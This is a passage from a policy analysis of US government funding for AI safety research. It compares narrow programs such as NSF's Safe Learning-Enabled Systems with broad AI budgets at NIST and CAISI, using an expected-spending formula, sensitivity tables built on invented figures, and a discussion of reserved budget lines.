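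At least two more awards, apparently from the second round, run from October 2024 to September 2027, according to CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled machinery. One of them is also about self-driving vehicles. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now marks the program as archived, so researchers can't apply for new awards, and there is no sign of a third round. The program covered only two fiscal years, and its last deadline passed a year before President Trump returned to office, so its end isn't evidence that a change of party was the cause.

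For comparison, NSF put more than $800 million into AI overall in fiscal 2023, including about 500 new projects, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The same article counts Safe Learning-Enabled Systems among NSF's efforts on "trustworthy AI", one of four kinds of AI work the agency funds. The others are next-generation AI technology, uses of AI for social problems, and worker training.

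Another call, NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, had much broader aims. NSF's partners included the Defense Department, NIST, Intel and the bank Capital One. Together they wanted major advances across economic sectors and scientific fields, and the first theme on their list was AI for astronomy. An applicant could propose a very good project for that theme that didn't study safety and that NSF would have rejected under the narrow program.

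But NSF has also paid for relevant work outside the narrow program. It gave Northeastern University $9 million for a project that includes a platform where researchers can examine the internal computations of large language models. The narrow program capped awards at $1.5 million, so its two generative AI projects received at most $3 million in total.

The first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems equaled about 1.4 percent of what NSF spent on AI in fiscal 2023. If a similar fraction of the rest was relevant to safety, the broad budget funded as much safety work as the narrow program did. But advocates couldn't take credit for most of that money, because NSF would have spent it even if no one had asked for "trustworthy" AI.

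### How small a relevant share is worth accepting?

Advocates can compare a narrow request with a broad one by estimating how much relevant spending each would produce:

**expected relevant spending = p × B × r ÷ (1 − s)**

Here p is the chance that the government funds the program, B is the program's yearly budget, r is the relevant share, and s is the chance that a funded program survives from one year to the next.

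The last part of the formula is the average number of years a funded program lasts. The program is certain to spend money in the first year, and the probability that it still does is s in the second year, s × s in the third, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1 ÷ (1 − s). A program with an 80 percent chance of surviving each year lasts five years on average, and one with a 90 percent chance lasts ten.

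The figures in this example are invented, although $55 million is also the fiscal 2026 minimum for NIST's AI research.

| | Narrow program | Broad program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding (p) | 20% | 70% |
| Yearly budget (B) | $20 million | $55 million |
| Yearly chance of survival (s) | 80% | 90% |
| Average life once funded | 5 years | 10 years |
| Expected total spending | $20 million | $385 million |
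| Relevant share (r) | 90% | Unknown |
| Expected relevant spending | $18 million | $385 million × r |

The broad program matches the narrow one if its relevant share is about 5 percent ($18 million ÷ $385 million), so an advocate could accept even a program that spent 19 of every 20 dollars on other aims.

To match a narrow program, a broad one needs a much higher share of relevant spending if most of its money isn't new. Suppose NIST would spend $50 million a year on AI anyway, and the broad label raises that to $55 million. The label adds only $5 million a year, or $35 million over the program's expected life. About 51 percent of that extra money would have to be relevant to match the narrow program. The share of NIST's whole AI budget that goes to safety doesn't matter, because the agency would have spent the other $50 million in the same way.

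NIST may be closer to the second case. Its AI funding rose from $51 million to $56 million in fiscal 2026, but nobody knows how much of that increase was due to the label.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how far the result depends on the invented figures.

| Changed assumption | Relevant share needed if all $55 million is new | Relevant share needed if only $5 million is new |
|---|---|---|
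| None | 5% | 51% |
| The broad program also has an 80% yearly chance of survival | 9% | More than 100% |
| The narrow program has a 40% chance of funding | 9% | More than 100% |
| Only the first three years count | 8% | 93% |
| The broad program's relevant share falls by a tenth each year | 9% in the first year | 98% in the first year |
| Only 18% of the narrow program's spending is relevant | 1% | 10% |

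If all the money is new, the broad program is easily the better choice under any of these assumptions, unless it spends almost nothing on the original aim. If only $5 million is new, either program could be better, and in two rows the broad program can't match the narrow one even if all the extra money is relevant. An advocate should find out how much the agency would have spent anyway before trying to pin down the exact relevant share.

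The three-year row matters for AI because the technology changes quickly. Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI within a few years gains little from a program's chance of surviving for a decade. The row on falling relevance is closer to what people fear from dilution than a fixed share is. Civil defense followed neither pattern. Its relevant share stayed high for years and then collapsed within months.

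The last row uses the strict count of NSF's first round of awards. A narrow program may also be less relevant than its title suggests, because people other than its advocates may run it and researchers apply with their own interests in mind. In that case, a broad program doesn't have to be very relevant to match it. Advocates often compare a disappointing broad program with an ideal narrow one, which leaves out this possibility.

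### What does the calculation leave out?

A broad program may make legislators less willing to fund a narrow one because they feel they have dealt with the subject. The calculation roughly accounts for this by assuming that advocates can have only one of the two. If they could ask for both without hurting either request, any relevant spending in the broad program would be a gain. If the broad request instead cut the narrow program's chance of funding from 20 to 10 percent, advocates would lose $9 million in expected relevant spending. The broad program could make up for that loss with a relevant share of about 2 percent, or 26 percent if it adds only $5 million.

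Crowding out costs more if the narrow request is about to become more popular. A serious AI incident might raise its chance of being funded from 20 to 60 percent, and its expected value to $54 million. Advocates who had given it up for a broad program would then need a relevant share of 14 percent to break even. If their label had brought in only $5 million a year, they couldn't break even at any share.

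There is little direct evidence on how often crowding out happens. NSF's example suggests it isn't inevitable, because the agency funded a narrow safety program while spending heavily on other AI research. A broad program can even make a narrow one easier to start by hiring people who know how to run it. CAISI, for example, could use its existing staff to begin a new series of tests much sooner than an office with no staff yet.

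The calculation also leaves out useful skills that people learn on other projects. NSF wanted Safe Learning-Enabled Systems to create a community of researchers, and a student who learns to test driving software might later test chatbots. If each dollar of seemingly irrelevant work eventually did as much good as five cents of relevant work, the $55 million program would be worth having even if the relevant share were zero. If only $5 million were new, each dollar would have to do as much good as about 51 cents of relevant work, which is hard to believe.

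Skills also don't transfer automatically. FEMA's civil defense staff had communications equipment and planning experience that Florida needed after Hurricane Andrew, but officials had no procedure for sending them. If advocates expect general AI researchers to help in an emergency, someone has to arrange that beforehand.

More seriously, a broad program can give legislators a false idea of what it covers. Long after Witt's reorganization, FEMA still had legal duties to advise the president on wartime mobilization and to coordinate civil defense. A member of Congress could therefore have read the law and concluded that FEMA would protect civilians in a major war. They would have had to study the agency's staffing and plans to learn that it had no organized program for doing so. The same could happen with an AI center whose mandate includes "national security risks" but whose staff mostly compare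 the performance of American and Chinese models.

The formula's lowest score is zero, for a program with no relevant spending, but a program can also leave the people who campaigned for it worse off than if it didn't exist. This would happen if members of Congress rejected safety rules for AI companies because they believed a government laboratory was already watching for dangerous systems. Advocates can reduce this risk by saying plainly how little the money covers, though that makes the program sound less impressive when they ask for funding.

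Finally, the formula treats every relevant dollar as equally valuable. The first few million dollars for a neglected kind of test may pay for the most important experiments, and later money for minor improvements. This can favor either program. A broad program's small relevant share might cover the most urgent work, or it might be split among a dozen projects too small to finish anything.

### Can a broad bill protect a narrow line?

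Advocates could also ask Congress to fund a program under a broad label and reserve part of the money for a specific purpose, such as testing whether AI models can escape human control.

Reserving part of the broad program's budget could greatly increase relevant spending. Suppose Congress reserves $10 million of the $55 million, and 90 percent of the reserved money and 5 percent of the rest goes to relevant work (these figures are also invented). Relevant spending rises from $2.75 million to $11.25 million a year. With a 70 percent chance of funding and an average life of ten years, the program's expected relevant spending rises from about $19 million to $79 million. Reserving the money would be worthwhile even if it lost enough supporters to cut the chance of funding from 70 percent to 20 percent.

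But this assumes the agency wouldn't have done the work anyway. If it already spent $6 million a year on such tests, a $10 million minimum would add at most $4 million, and nothing if officials could meet the minimum by relabeling other projects. In that case, the line would mainly help later, if a new director wanted to cut the tests.

The budget line would therefore need careful wording, including a minimum amount, preferably in the act itself. Advocates could follow NSF in listing what doesn't count, such as tests of ordinary performance and comparisons with foreign models, unless they measure a listed danger. A yearly report on the line's spending would let Congress see whether the agency was following the definition.

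Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was a temporary version of the mixed design. Congress funds NSF for research in general, and NSF officials reserved a small part of the money for safety. The philanthropic contribution probably helped persuade them. The donor put $5 million toward a $20 million program, although some of the public money might have paid for similar research on robots anyway. A few agency officials can create such a program without waiting for Congress to write it into a bill, but they can also let it expire without much notice.

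A protected line may cause trouble with the rest of the coalition. If the people who want safety tests get a reserved $10 million, supporters of work on fairness, small businesses, children and cybersecurity can each reasonably ask for the same. Five such lines would take $50 million of the $55 million. The agency would then have little money to move when the technology changed, and would lose much of the flexibility that Roberts admired in civil defense. Opponents could also more easily identify the line they disliked, as they did with officers' housing in the Nunn–Lugar program, but they could remove it without ending the rest.

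Congress may also find it easier to divide existing money than to add more. The House Science Committee, for example, gave CAISI new tasks but put off the question of funding. Reserving, say, a fifth of the center's budget for the tests would not raise the bill's total cost, but the amount would rise and fall with that budget. A fixed minimum of $10 million would protect the tests better, and any cut would then fall on the work the other coalition members wanted.
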